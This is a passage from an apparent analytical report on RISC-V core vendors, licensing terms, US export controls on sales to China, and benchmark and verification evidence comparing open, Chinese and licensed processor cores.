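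In April 2026, SiFive announced that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.65 billion from a group that included Nvidia (SiFive, 2026). Patrick Little, the chief executive, expected this to be the last round before a public offering, according to Reuters' *Chip Designer SiFive Raises $400 Million from Atreides, Nvidia* (2026). As a private company, SiFive doesn't have to disclose what it earns in China, but a US listing would oblige it to publish full accounts, probably with revenue by region.

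SiFive plans to spend the money it has raised mainly on cores for data centres. *SiFive raises again as CPUs return to the center*, from Jon Peddie Research, expected China to remain part of the business but described AI data centres as the more immediate prospect. If that is right, a tighter US rule would cost SiFive less than it would have a few years ago, when the company was short of money and looking to China for growth.

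Andes, founded in 2005, has been listed on the Taiwan Stock Exchange since 2017. Andes Technology (2025) reported that AI customers provided 38 percent of its 2024 revenue. PR Times' *Andes Technology Q4 2025 Financials* (2025) gives revenue of NT$1.478 billion (about $47 million) and a net loss of NT$415 million. These figures are labelled as fourth-quarter results but almost certainly cover the whole year, since one quarter's revenue would otherwise have exceeded the total for 2024. Andes also cites an estimate by the SHD Group, a market researcher, that Andes holds more than 30 percent of the market for RISC-V core licences.

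Andes Technology makes 31 percent of its sales in the United States, its second-largest market. In July 2025 it presented Condor Computing, its American design unit, as the centre of its high-performance strategy (Andes Technology, 2025). Condor's engineers had already run Linux on an emulated version of their new core, and Andes expected to have the core ready for a first customer by the end of that year.

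RTL that Condor's engineers write in the United States stays under US export rules even after it reaches Andes's headquarters in Hsinchu, including when Andes offers the core to a Chinese customer. RTL that Andes's engineers write in Hsinchu falls mainly under Taiwanese law. Taiwan has its own list of restricted customers and added Huawei and SMIC to it in June 2025. Andes has given the US government more authority over its products by moving its most ambitious core to an American team.

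### The other vendors

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker majority-owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, bought MIPS in 2025. MIPS once had its own instruction set and now designs RISC-V cores, chiefly for cars and industrial machines. Wasson (2026), in *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership*, argued that carmakers should choose RISC-V because they can change core suppliers and keep their software. Wasson has a commercial interest as chief executive of MIPS, but the argument is sound for software. Changing the core inside a chip still requires designing and making a new chip. As Wasson also noted, a vehicle platform may stay in production for more than ten years, so a carmaker needs its core vendor's help for a long time.

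Codasip grew out of research at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic and has its headquarters in Munich, so European dual-use rules govern most of its exports. Its cores are smaller than SiFive's server designs, and it is better known for Codasip Studio, software that customers can use to modify a processor.

Three Chinese suppliers offer substitutes, and no US refusal can stop them from delivering cores they wrote themselves. XuanTie is the processor line of DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, which has also published the RTL of several older XuanTie cores. Nuclei, founded in 2018, sells general-purpose cores from 32 to 64 bits and special lines for payment security, cars and AI, according to a JW Insights profile. It is preparing to go public. DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi-backed Nuclei Sys tests public markets with RISC-V expansion still costly* (2026) put its gross margin above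 80 percent, yet its research spending exceeds its revenue. This is typical of the trade, because a finished core costs almost nothing to copy but a new one is expensive to design. StarFive began in 2018 as SiFive's Chinese affiliate and later developed its own cores.

Vendors' shipment figures are hard to compare because SiFive counts cores while Alibaba counts chips, and a chip may have one core or sixty-four. SiFive reports more than 10 billion cores across over 500 designs. Alibaba put XuanTie's total above 6 billion chips in October 2026, according to *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (冀, 2026), an article on that month's RISC-V China Summit. Most RISC-V chips so far have been small controllers for appliances, sensors and factory equipment, so neither total is much evidence of who can supply a server core.

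### What the customer receives

Vendors keep signed licences confidential, so outsiders rarely know the terms of a particular deal. The steps below therefore describe common industry practice.

A sale generally starts with an evaluation. The customer signs a confidentiality agreement and gets documentation, along with either a simulation model or a version of the core for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reprogram to behave like another circuit. The customer can then run its own programs and estimate the core's speed without seeing the full RTL.

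After signing a licence, the customer chooses the number of cores, the amount of cache, and whether to include a vector unit and how wide to make it. Some vendors run the configuration tool themselves and send the RTL for that one version, while others give the customer the tool to generate further versions. Codasip Studio gives the customer the most control over the design. The customer edits a high-level description of the processor, and the software generates both the RTL and a matching compiler.

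The main delivery is the RTL, usually in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Some vendors provide readable source code. Others encrypt it so that only certain EDA programs can process it, or scramble the names inside it to make it hard to follow. The rest of the package usually includes:

- test benches, which check that the customer has connected the core correctly but are much smaller than the verification suite the vendor uses in-house;
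- scripts and timing constraints for the EDA software, sometimes with a sample layout for one manufacturing process;
- a compiler, a debugger and basic drivers, including support for any instructions the vendor has added;
- manuals and a list of known bugs.

For the next year or more, the vendor's engineers answer questions, fix bugs and may review the design before tape-out. Customers often need this help most in the final months, when a bug in the core can delay the whole chip.

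The contract also lets the customer make and sell chips containing the core under the vendor's copyrights and patents. The vendor often promises, up to a limit, to defend or compensate the customer if someone else sues over the core. The listing application of ESWIN Computing, a Beijing chip company that joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in 2026, shows why such a promise is valuable. In HKEX's *風險因素* ("Risk Factors"), ESWIN warned that a patent claim could force it to buy a licence or redesign its chips, and that it might have to compensate its own customers. It had no litigation insurance. It also warned that licensors of open-source technology generally give no assurances about the technology's origin. A designer who uses an open core must bear this risk or find another company willing to take it on.

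### Fees and royalties

Customers usually pay a licence fee, an annual charge for support, and a royalty on each chip sold. The licence fee is often paid in instalments at signing, delivery and tape-out. The royalty may be a fixed sum or a percentage of the chip's price.

Suppose a company pays a fee of $1 million and a royalty of 1 percent on a chip that sells for $3. If it ships 20 million chips, the fee is 5 cents per chip and the royalty is 3 cents. If it ships only 200,000, the fee is $5 per chip, more than the chip's selling price, while the royalty is still 3 cents. The up-front fee therefore drives small companies towards open cores, while a large producer cares more about the royalty.

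The split between licence fees and royalties varies by vendor. VeriSilicon, a Shanghai company that licenses many kinds of circuit block and provides design services, stated in HKEX's *業務* ("Business") that it ranked eighth in the world by total IP revenue in 2025 but sixth by licence fees. Its royalties must therefore be smaller than those of the companies ranked near it.

Vendors of RISC-V cores earn modest sums even in China. ESWIN's application cites an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Chinese sales of RISC-V main-control chips rose from 100 million yuan in 2020 to 16.1 billion yuan in 2024. A 1 percent royalty on all of those 2024 sales would earn all core vendors together 161 million yuan, or about $22 million.

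### What a later refusal can withdraw

A refusal before delivery leaves the customer with no core. After delivery, its effect depends on what the customer already holds.

| Part of the package | After the vendor stops supplying |
|---|---|
| Readable RTL | The customer keeps it and can repair or change it |
| Encrypted RTL | The customer can still build the chip but can't easily repair the core |
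| Configuration tool | It works until the licence key expires |
| Test benches and scripts | The customer keeps them and has to adapt them to any new process |
| Bug fixes and engineering support | They stop |
| New generations of the core | They stop |
| Copyright licence and patent cover | They depend on the contract |

The harm to a company cut off by its vendor therefore depends on timing. A company that has just received its RTL still has a year or more of integration ahead and would badly need the vendor's engineers. Once a chip is in production, its maker has already found and worked around most of the core's faults, so being cut off does little harm until it wants a faster successor. A rule that stops deliveries today would have its main effect two or three years later, on chips that companies have not yet begun to design.

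The contract may allow the vendor to end the licence and demand that the customer destroy its copies. To enforce this, the vendor might have to sue in a Chinese court over a termination that the US government had forced on it. A Chinese company that sells only at home could risk ignoring the termination more easily than one with customers in Europe or the United States, where the vendor could try to block imports of the chips.

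US law still applies to American RTL after delivery. If BIS adds a customer to the Entity List, passing the RTL or a layout made from it to a design-service firm may require a licence, but no agency can see a file transfer between two offices in Shanghai. The Entity List doesn't generally prohibit payments, so a vendor may keep collecting royalties from a listed customer even though it can no longer answer that customer's questions.

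### What vendors say about export controls

SiFive does not appear to publish an ECCN for any of its cores, though it clearly classifies them. SiFive (2023) advertised for someone to run its export compliance worldwide, whose duties included classifying products and applying to US authorities for licences. Some of its business evidently needed licences, or the company expected it would.

SiFive's sales message was more relaxed. At a company forum in Beijing, probably in 2023, vice-president Jack Kang said SiFive was free to export its commercial cores to mainland Chinese customers unless they were on the Entity List. Kang also announced that SiFive would expand its Chinese team, Pan reported in *Amid intensifying tech war, 1 US chip design firm sees opportunity*. SiFive was still seeking business in China a year or so later. It sponsored the RISC-V China Summit and described its booth and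 talks there in *RISC-V World Tour; Munich, Hangzhou, Santa Clara and Russia??* (2024).

Kang was speaking to potential buyers, and his remark is not a BIS ruling, but it is consistent with the 3E002 thresholds for the cores SiFive was selling then. The P550 has no vector unit. The P670 has two 128-bit vector units, which stay within the limits if each fused multiply-add counts as one result. The X390, which SiFive (2023) announced with the P870 that October, is harder to reconcile with the remark because its 1,024-bit vector registers just reach the entry's minimum of 32 elements. On a plain reading, SiFive would need a licence to send the X390's RTL to any customer in China.

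ESWIN's account as a buyer is similar to Kang's. The company told investors that it relies on some US-origin items, which it can normally receive and use without a licence, and that it directly imports only intellectual property or services from the United States. It reported no interruption by its manufacturing, testing or design-software partners between 2022 and September 2025. ESWIN has reason to play down such risks when seeking investors, but it may also face legal action if its prospectus misleads them.

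### Chinese chips with SiFive cores

Several Chinese companies have built or planned chips around SiFive designs. StarFive's JH7110, from 2022, has four of SiFive's U74 cores and is used in many of the cheap RISC-V boards that hobbyists and software developers buy. Sophgo's planned SG2380 chip was to have sixteen P670 cores and SiFive's X280 vector processor, according to Yuan's *Chinese chip company SophGo develops 64-core RISC-V chip with firm SiFive*.

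ESWIN's EIC77 series, unveiled in early 2024, combines SiFive processor cores with a graphics unit from the British company Imagination and ESWIN's own AI accelerator. One version has two dies and is designed for AI PCs. Peddie noted in *RISC-V SoC with GPU from Eswin* that SiFive used an ESWIN chip on one of its own developer boards. For a time, therefore, American customers who wanted to try a SiFive core bought it inside a Chinese chip.

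ESWIN used SiFive's cores in its EIC77 chips even though it was already designing its own. In HKEX's *歷史、發展及公司架構* ("History, Development and Corporate Structure"), it dated its first 32-bit RISC-V core to 2021, two years after its founding, and its first 64-bit core to 2023. It probably licensed SiFive's cores because its first 64-bit core was too slow or arrived too late for the EIC77 chips. ESWIN had money for engineering. It spent between 1.3 and 1.5 billion yuan on research each year from 2022 to 2024, though only part of that can have gone into processor cores. Since a company of this size still chose to license, being refused a licence in 2022 or 2023 would probably have hurt it.

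### Chinese server-class cores

Chinese designers gained another domestic core to choose from on 19 August 2026, when StarFive launched the Dubhe-100, a server core that supports RVA23. Design & Reuse's *StarFive Launches Server-Class RISC-V IP to Accelerate Its Strategic Expansion*, a copy of the company's announcement, calls it one of the first such cores in China that customers can receive. The Dubhe-100 can issue six instructions per cycle and track 256 at once. It runs them out of order, starting later instructions while earlier ones wait for data. StarFive emphasises that this applies to vector instructions too, so one slow vector operation doesn't hold up the rest.

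A server chip needs much more than a core, and StarFive sells much of the rest. The Dubhe-100 comes in clusters of one, two or four cores. StarFive's on-chip network can connect up to 256 cores on one die, and two other blocks handle interrupts and control which parts of memory each device may access. Linux and the KVM virtualisation software already run on the platform. One early customer is designing a server processor with the core, and StarFive's engineers will modify the design for individual customers. A Chinese company would once have had to seek this kind of package from SiFive.

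Other Chinese companies are further along. At the October 2026 summit, the Hangzhou company SpacemiT and the XiangShan team presented the V100, a finished server chip. SpacemiT's chief executive, Chen Zhijian, said the chip took about three years to develop and that the company designed the key circuit blocks itself.

All of this information comes from the sellers. The width of a core and the number of instructions it can track limit its speed but don't determine it. Outsiders can't run their own programs on the Dubhe-100 until someone sells a chip that contains it. SiFive announced the P870 in October 2023, and its BigSky development server with 32 of those cores appeared in August 2026 (Lilly, 2026, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*). At the same pace, the first Dubhe-100 server would arrive in mid-2029, or somewhat earlier because StarFive's first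 customer has already started work. Rong Zhicheng, a co-founder of the Shenzhen processor company RiVAI, told the summit's reporters that software adaptation and system tuning alone can take more than a year for a high-end processor.

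## Benchmarks: how open and Chinese cores compare with licensed ones

A company that cannot license the core it wants will look for an open core or a Chinese one. Many of these would be good enough for an appliance or a sensor. Servers are more demanding, and in 2022 Alibaba failed to get Arm's fastest server cores. The evidence on whether other cores can replace those comes from scores that designers report for their own cores, often before a chip exists, and from outsiders' tests of finished chips, which have been less favorable.

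### XiangShan's origins and design

The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), started the XiangShan project in 2019. According to XiangShan's documentation, the earliest code in its repository comes from NutShell, a processor from a teaching programme called One Student One Chip, and work on XiangShan itself began in June 2020. The team also adapted published American code, including a floating-point unit from Berkeley and a cache from SiFive.

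Sixteen companies later formed an alliance around the project, and industry members founded the non-profit Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip, which develops XiangShan with them. China Mobile, China Telecom, ZTE, Alibaba and Tencent are helping to design the next version of its server core, according to 冀's article on the October 2026 summit. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has more than 600 researchers working on RISC-V hardware and 400 on software, according to its *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026). A company that adopts XiangShan can therefore expect fixes and new versions without depending on a foreign vendor.

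The team publishes the RTL under the Mulan Permissive Software License, version 2, whose Chinese and English texts are equally binding. Companies may change the core and sell chips containing it without publishing their changes.

The team sent the first generation of XiangShan, Yanqihu, to the factory in July 2021. The chip ran at 1.3 GHz on a 28-nanometre process and started Linux the following January. The second generation, Nanhu, targeted 2 GHz on a 14-nanometre process, and a test chip of its second version reached 2.5 GHz. The third, Kunminghu, is the server design. *XiangShan* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a presentation by the project's engineers, described Nanhu and Kunminghu as parallel product lines with separate development teams. Nanhu is for industrial control, and its reference target is Arm's Cortex-A76, a phone core from 2018. Kunminghu's target is the Neoverse N2, from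 the Arm server line that gives up some speed for efficiency. Neither design targets Arm's faster V series, the one Alibaba wanted.

Kunminghu is a large core. It predicts up to two branches per cycle so that it can fetch instructions before it knows which path the program will take. It decodes six instructions per cycle and maps the 32 integer registers that programs can name onto 224 physical ones, which lets instructions run out of order without overwriting one another's results. Up to 160 entries, each holding up to six small operations, can be in progress at once. The core has four integer units, four floating-point units, four 128-bit vector units, three load pipes and two store pipes. Its pipeline has 13 stages, and a wrong branch prediction causes a 16-cycle delay.

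Unpublished American RTL like this would probably need a licence for export to China. If each vector unit can finish a full-width floating-point operation every cycle, the core produces eight 64-bit results per cycle (4 × 2), and the limit in 3E002.b is four. XiangShan's RTL is outside the EAR only because the team publishes it.

In the documentation, last updated in May 2024, the team admitted that a big gap remained between XiangShan and mainstream industrial processors. By August 2024, Wang and colleagues were listing partners' projects on processes from 28 to 5 nanometres, including a server processor and an AI accelerator.

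### The score of 16.5 points per GHz

Most claims about these cores use SPEC CPU2006, a set of benchmark programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose members include the main computer makers. The set includes a compiler, a file compressor and a chess program. A tester times each program and divides a fixed reference time by the result:

ratio = reference time ÷ measured time

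The score is the geometric mean of the ratios. A machine that scores 30 is on average 30 times as fast as the reference machine, a Sun workstation from the 1990s. Integer and floating-point programs have separate scores. Dividing a score by the clock speed in GHz gives points per GHz, a rough measure of how much work the core does in each cycle. The result also depends on the caches, memory and compiler.

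In March 2026 Bao Yungang, deputy director of the Institute of Computing Technology, said that XiangShan had reached 16.5 points per GHz and was the most powerful open-source RISC-V core in the world. The academy's account describes the figure as "measured" but does not specify the core's version, its clock speed, whether the score is for integer or floating-point programs, or whether the team tested silicon or a simulation. Design & Reuse's *China's tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026) gives the same figure, but it is a repost of a South China Morning Post story that took the number from the state-backed *Science and Technology Daily*, so the press coverage is not independent confirmation.

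The team's earlier results suggest what the number might be. In August 2024 Wang and colleagues reported an integer score of 44.00 for Kunminghu at 3 GHz, or 14.7 points per GHz. With extra compiler optimisations the score rose to 49.96, or 16.7 per GHz. The engineers calculated both scores from short samples of the benchmark programs, which they ran on simulated RTL with a software model of the memory. The 3 GHz was an assumption, because an RTL simulator counts cycles and doesn't measure the clock speed a real chip will reach.

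*英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026), published in June by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives a second figure for the open core, 14.78 points per GHz. The two figures from 2026 are close to the two simulated results from 2024, one with the extra compiler optimisations and one without. They may well describe much the same core under different compiler settings. The 16.5 may come from another simulation, or from a test chip that performed as the simulation predicted.

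Compiler settings can easily account for a gap of this size. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2017 Rate* collects one tester's unofficial results on SPEC's 2017 suite. An AMD desktop processor scored 8.19 with ordinary compiler settings and 9.31 when the tester let the compiler optimise across the whole program and used a faster memory allocator. The increase was 14 percent, the same as Kunminghu's simulated gain.

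SPEC retired CPU2006 in 2018, and in July SPEC (2026) published a result for an Intel server on CPU2026, a suite two generations newer. Chinese designers still use CPU2006, which at least lets them compare a new core with their earlier ones. Huxiu describes 15 points per GHz as the industry's entry threshold for high-performance computing, and reports that at least five commercial Chinese vendors have passed it, some with scores of 16 to 18. StarFive's Dubhe-100 scores exactly 15, with Arm's Cortex-A78 as its reference, according to *赛昉发布国内首款可交付服务器级RISC-V CPU内核昉·天枢-100* (2026), a machine-written DoNews item.

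### Why a score per GHz can mislead

For buyers, a chip's clock speed matters as much as the work it does per cycle. The jia.je tests ran the 2017 suite on one core of each of these server processors, with the same operating system and compiler settings. The last column is the score divided by the clock speed.

| Processor | Core | Clock (GHz) | Score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9R45 | Zen 5 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 2.29 |
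| AWS Graviton 5 | Arm Neoverse V3 | 3.3 | 9.89 | 3.00 |
| Intel Xeon 6975P-C | Redwood Cove | 3.9 | 8.03 | 2.06 |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920, cloud version | Huawei's own | 2.9 | 6.02 | 2.08 |
| Loongson 3C6000S | LA664 | 2.2 | 4.54 | 2.06 |

The Chinese company Loongson's core does as much work per cycle as Intel's, but the Intel processor scores 77 percent higher because its clock is much faster. A company could truthfully describe the two as equal by reporting only the per-cycle scores in the last column.

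A slower clock can raise a chip's score per GHz, because memory chips don't slow down with the processor. Suppose a program takes 1 second at 3 GHz, two-thirds of it computing and one-third waiting for memory. At 1.5 GHz the computing takes twice as long but the waiting doesn't change, so the total is 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3 seconds. The chip runs the program at 60 percent of its original speed with half the clock, so its score per GHz rises by a fifth.

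The next table applies the same arithmetic to XiangShan and to SpacemiT's X100 core. Its scores are on the 2006 scale, so they can't be compared with those in the table above.

| Core | Clock (GHz) | Points per GHz | Resulting score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yanqihu | 1.3 | About 7 | 9 | Finished chip |
| Nanhu V2 | 2.5 | About 10 | 25 | Test chip |
| Kunminghu | 3.0 | 14.7 to 16.7 | 44 to 50 | Simulation |
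| Kunminghu in SpacemiT's V100 | 2.1 | 14.7 to 16.5, if the claims hold | 31 to 35 | Estimate |
| SpacemiT X100 in the V100 | 2.4 | Just over 9 | 22 | Estimate from the company's figure |

Nanhu scored about 10 points per GHz in silicon, against 8.5 in simulation, although Wang and colleagues don't say whether the settings were the same. Their simulations have not greatly overstated the work done per cycle, but Kunminghu's first server product runs at only 70 percent of the clock speed that the designers assumed.

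### SpacemiT's V100

That product is SpacemiT's V100 of October 2026. Its 46 cores are six Kunminghu cores running at up to 2.1 GHz and forty of SpacemiT's own X100 cores running at up to 2.4 GHz. ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026) also lists a 12-nanometre process, a 120-watt power rating, eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory and 52 PCIe 5.0 lanes for storage and accelerators. Two chips can share one server. SpacemiT describes the V100 as the first chip to comply fully with RISC-V's server specification, and the chip also supports RVA23, so a standard operating system should start on it much as it would on an Intel server.

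On the estimates above, the six Kunminghu cores would supply less than a fifth of the chip's total integer performance if every core could run unhindered. Most of the performance would come from the X100, for which SpacemiT's *RISC-V Breakthrough* (2025) claimed more than 9 points per GHz. The Kunminghu cores look more like a first commercial trial of the open core.

SpacemiT's X100 also began as a published core, Alibaba's XuanTie OpenC910, according to heise online's *RISC-V CPU for servers with 12-nanometer technology from China*, which described an earlier plan for up to 64 cores at up to 2.5 GHz. Tom's Hardware's *China's SpacemiT develops 64-core RISC-V datacenter CPU* likened the X100's speed on a single task to that of Intel Xeon and AMD Opteron server processors from about ten years ago. That is slow for a new server, but adequate for storage systems and for websites that handle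 many small requests at once.

SpacemiT's approach is probably the most realistic model for a company that has lost access to licensed cores. It spent years adapting an open core and kept the result as its own product. Chen Zhijian's remark that SpacemiT designed the key circuit blocks itself is accurate only in the sense that its engineers rewrote and extended Alibaba's published design.

### OpenC910, BOOM and CVA6

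XiangShan has had most of the attention, but designers can choose among several other open cores. BOOM, the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine, is an American university design that researchers often use for experiments. CVA6 is a smaller, in-order core with industry support. It began at ETH Zurich, and the OpenHW Group now maintains it. OpenC910 is an out-of-order core that Alibaba had already sold.

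Comparisons between such cores usually don't separate the effects of the core from those of the chip around it. *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (Fuguet, 2025) avoids this by implementing OpenC910, CVA6 and a new version called CVA6S+ in the same 22-nanometre process, with the same tools and inside the same open chip design. CVA6S+ is 34.4 percent faster than the basic CVA6 because it can start two instructions per cycle instead of one. The measurements also cast doubt on the common belief that an out-of-order core such as OpenC910 needs much more area and energy to achieve its speed.

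Fuguet left BOOM and XiangShan out of this comparison and noted that both use Chisel, a hardware language with limited support in industrial EDA software. The XiangShan team also delivers its core in Verilog, which every commercial tool accepts. But a program generates that Verilog from the Chisel source, and engineers debugging it late in a project may prefer handwritten code.

### The Jülich tests

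The best independent evidence on finished RISC-V chips comes from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. *Great Expectations* (Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks five RISC-V cores in four chips against Nvidia's Grace processor. Grace has 72 Neoverse V2 cores, which belong to the Arm series that Alibaba could not license, so the comparison approximates what a customer loses when it is refused a license.

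SpacemiT supplied three of the cores: the X60 in its K1 chip, and the X100 and A100 in its K3. The K3 was not yet on sale, and the researchers accessed it through a cloud test service. The fourth was the C920v2 from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, used in Sophgo's 64-core SG2044 server chip. The fifth was SiFive's X280, which does supporting work inside an AI accelerator from the American company Tenstorrent.

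The first test measured how many 64-bit floating-point operations a core completes per cycle, counting a fused multiply-add as two. The next test mixed in instructions that load data, because real programs have to fetch the numbers they work on.

| Core | Clock (GHz) | Peak per core (GFLOPS) | Operations per cycle, arithmetic only | With one load per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpacemiT X60 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
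| SpacemiT X100 | 2.2 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| SpacemiT A100 | 1.8 | 14.4 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| T-Head C920v2 | 2.6 | 20.8 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| SiFive X280 | 1.75 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Arm Neoverse V2 (Grace) | 3.1, at most 3.456 | 55.3 | 16.0 | 9.9 |

All five RISC-V cores reach their advertised peak when they only do arithmetic, but they differ greatly once they have to load data. The A100 and X100 have about the same peak, yet when loading data the A100 loses 93 percent of its throughput while the X100 keeps more than half. The A100 probably slows down because its arithmetic and loading circuits compete for the same path.

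Nassyr and colleagues also ran standard scientific computing tests. When multiplying large matrices, the two K3 cores reached 76 to 80 percent of their theoretical peak in double precision. The SG2044 had the highest total of the RISC-V chips, about 560 GFLOPS, but only 42 percent of its peak. Fourier transforms, which need far more data for each calculation, suited the out-of-order C920v2 and X100 better than the other RISC-V cores. Grace was still three to five times as fast as any of them.

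High Performance Linpack (HPL) solves a large system of equations and determines the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. One Grace core reached 46.4 GFLOPS on it, and one SG2044 core reached 5.5. With all 64 cores in use, the SG2044 spent more than half its time on one preparatory step that is hard to divide among them. A companion test, HPCG, has irregular data and depends mainly on memory. The A100 was the best RISC-V core on one of HPCG's arithmetic steps, at 0.34 GFLOPS per core against Grace's 0.77. The gap was much wider on memory, where the X100, the best RISC-V core, moved 0.49 GB per second per core and Grace moved 6.77. The SG2044 is missing from the HPCG results because its cluster was down for maintenance.

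The Chinese cores did well against the licensed RISC-V core in the group, SiFive's X280. SpacemiT's X100 matches the X280 on pure arithmetic, beats it by 40 percent when loads are frequent, and has a faster clock. However, the X280 is a simple in-order design, and SiFive has since moved on to the P870. The Chinese designs are improving quickly. On the HPCG steps that Nassyr and colleagues compared, the X100 was 2 to 3.5 times as fast as the X60, which SpacemiT released two years earlier.

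### Current server cores from SiFive and Arm

SiFive's P870 is the closest licensed equivalent of Kunminghu, but there is little data for comparing them directly. In SiFive's BigSky server, the P870 runs at 2 GHz with DDR5-5600 memory, according to Lilly. Its clock is slightly slower than Kunminghu's in the V100, and its memory is slightly faster. Both cores support RVA23. A fair ranking would require running the same programs, compiled the same way, on both machines. Until then, it seems reasonable to treat the two as rivals of the same class. If they are, a refusal by SiFive to license the P870 now harms a Chinese server designer less than it would have in 2023.

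Arm's cores are further ahead and still improving. Among jia.je's results that share an operating system and compiler options, Google's Axion processor scores 8.23 with Neoverse V2 cores, and Amazon's Graviton 5 scores 9.89 with the newer V3. The Neoverse N3, a successor to the N2 that Kunminghu was designed to match, scores 7.97. The two Chinese processors in the earlier table are not RISC-V designs, but they show what speed Chinese engineers have achieved on general software in manufactured chips. The Loongson has 46 percent of Graviton 5's single-core speed, and the Huawei processor has 61 percent.

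A data-centre operator may not need a Chinese core if it can buy foreign chips. Huxiu reported that Nvidia would start taking Chinese orders for Vera, its new Arm-based server processor, in August 2026 at the earliest, and that each chip would cost more than $20,000. Buying foreign chips does not help a Chinese company that wants to design its own processor.

### Separating the core, the memory and the factory

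Grace is a better core in a better memory system from a better factory, and the Jülich team concluded that the gap goes beyond clock speed and manufacturing. The HPL results allow a rough division. One Grace core was 46.4 ÷ 5.5, or about 8.5 times, as fast as one SG2044 core. Three factors multiply to give this number:

- clock speed: 3.456 ÷ 2.6 = 1.3
- arithmetic per cycle: 16 ÷ 8 = 2
- everything else: 8.5 ÷ (1.3 × 2) = about 3.2

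The last factor reflects how well each chip keeps its arithmetic units busy, which depends partly on software. Nvidia supplied a version of HPL tuned for Grace, while the Jülich team ran the SG2044 with math routines it had originally tuned for the X60. Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, got 8.02 GFLOPS from one SG2044 core. Their group in Bologna runs Monte Cimone, the cluster where the Jülich team tested the same chip. If this figure and the Jülich team's are for the same benchmark, as they appear to be, better software alone made the core almost 50 percent faster, and the unexplained factor falls from 3.2 to about 2.2.

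When many SG2044 cores work together, memory bandwidth limits their performance. One core can draw 7.8 GB per second from memory, but all 64 together draw only 107 GB per second, or 1.7 each. Each group of four cores shares a cache, and spreading 16 tasks across different groups doubled their bandwidth compared with packing them together. Using more than 16 cores added little bandwidth. A faster core would therefore do little for programs already limited by memory bandwidth, and the designer would have to improve the memory interface instead.

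The Bologna group found that the SG2044 is 8 to 15 times slower than Grace and an Intel Xeon on several tasks. But when running a language model, the SG2044 generated 17.4 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 14.0 for the Xeon system. It also used less energy per token than Grace or the Xeon. Text generation depends heavily on memory, which reduces the advantage of wide vector units.

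*Monte Cimone v3* (Venieri, Manoni and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tried to remove the effect of vector width. With 16 cores and results adjusted for width, the SG2044 reached 91 percent of Grace's performance and 46 percent of the Xeon's. The 91 percent figure may be too high. The group's later paper lists four 128-bit vectors for Grace and one for the SG2044, but the Jülich team measured a ratio of only two to one in actual arithmetic. If the adjustment used four to one, the SG2044's width-adjusted performance would be closer to half of Grace's.

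Neither group could isolate the effect of the manufacturing process, because TSMC makes the SG2044 on a 12-nanometre process and Grace on a much newer 4-nanometre-class one, and neither chip exists in both. The newer process allows faster clocks for the same power. It also fits more transistors into the same area, so Grace's wide vector units and large caches are partly due to the process too.

The V100 allows a cleaner comparison of the cores themselves because its two kinds of core come from the same factory and share the same memory, although each X100 has 2 MB of second-level cache and each Kunminghu core has 1 MB. If the claimed scores hold, Kunminghu should be 40 to 60 percent faster than the X100 despite its slower clock. Anyone with a V100 server can check this by running the same compiled program on both kinds of core.

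A Chinese designer limited to a 12-nanometre factory would gain wider vector arithmetic and probably a better-organised core from a Neoverse V2 licence. The designer would not gain Grace's clock speed, and the wide vector units would take up more of the chip and its power budget than they do in Grace. Refusing the licence would therefore deny the designer much less than the eightfold difference in the HPL results. The rest of that difference depends on access to advanced factories and on memory design.

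## Verification studies: what it takes to trust an open core

A company that licenses a proprietary core also pays for the vendor's testing, and earlier customers have often already manufactured chips with the core. A company that downloads an open core has to decide for itself how far to trust the RTL. XiangShan's engineers blamed the shortage of fast open processors on the complexity of designing and verifying them.

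Verification takes about half of the time in a chip project, and most projects run late, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers, 320 of whom worked on chips and the rest on FPGAs. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a blog post about the results, Harry Foster of Siemens reported that only 5 percent of the chip engineers had achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to sell. The figure in 2024 was 14.4 percent. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The sample also leans towards processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right, so the maker of a simple microcontroller should expect better odds.

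Testing a core on every possible input is impossible. The two 64-bit inputs to an addition have 2¹²⁸ combinations, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 10²² years. Engineers can prove an adder correct mathematically, but a fast core is hard to verify mostly because its instructions interfere with one another. XiangShan's Kunminghu core can have hundreds of operations in progress at once, and a bug may appear only when a cache miss, a wrong branch prediction and an interrupt occur within a few cycles of each other.

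### Architectural tests, Sail and Spike

RISC-V International publishes a set of architectural tests. Each is a short program that runs an instruction on chosen inputs and stores the results in a region of memory called the signature. Engineers run the program on the core and on a reference model, then compare the two signatures.

The official reference is a model written in Sail, a language developed mainly at the University of Cambridge for describing instruction sets precisely. The Sail definition of an instruction reads much like the pseudocode in a manual, but software can turn it into a simulator or into definitions for a theorem prover. Spike, a simulator that began at Berkeley, serves the same purpose as the Sail simulator and is widely used in co-simulation. The tests and both models are free to download, so no government can effectively withhold them.

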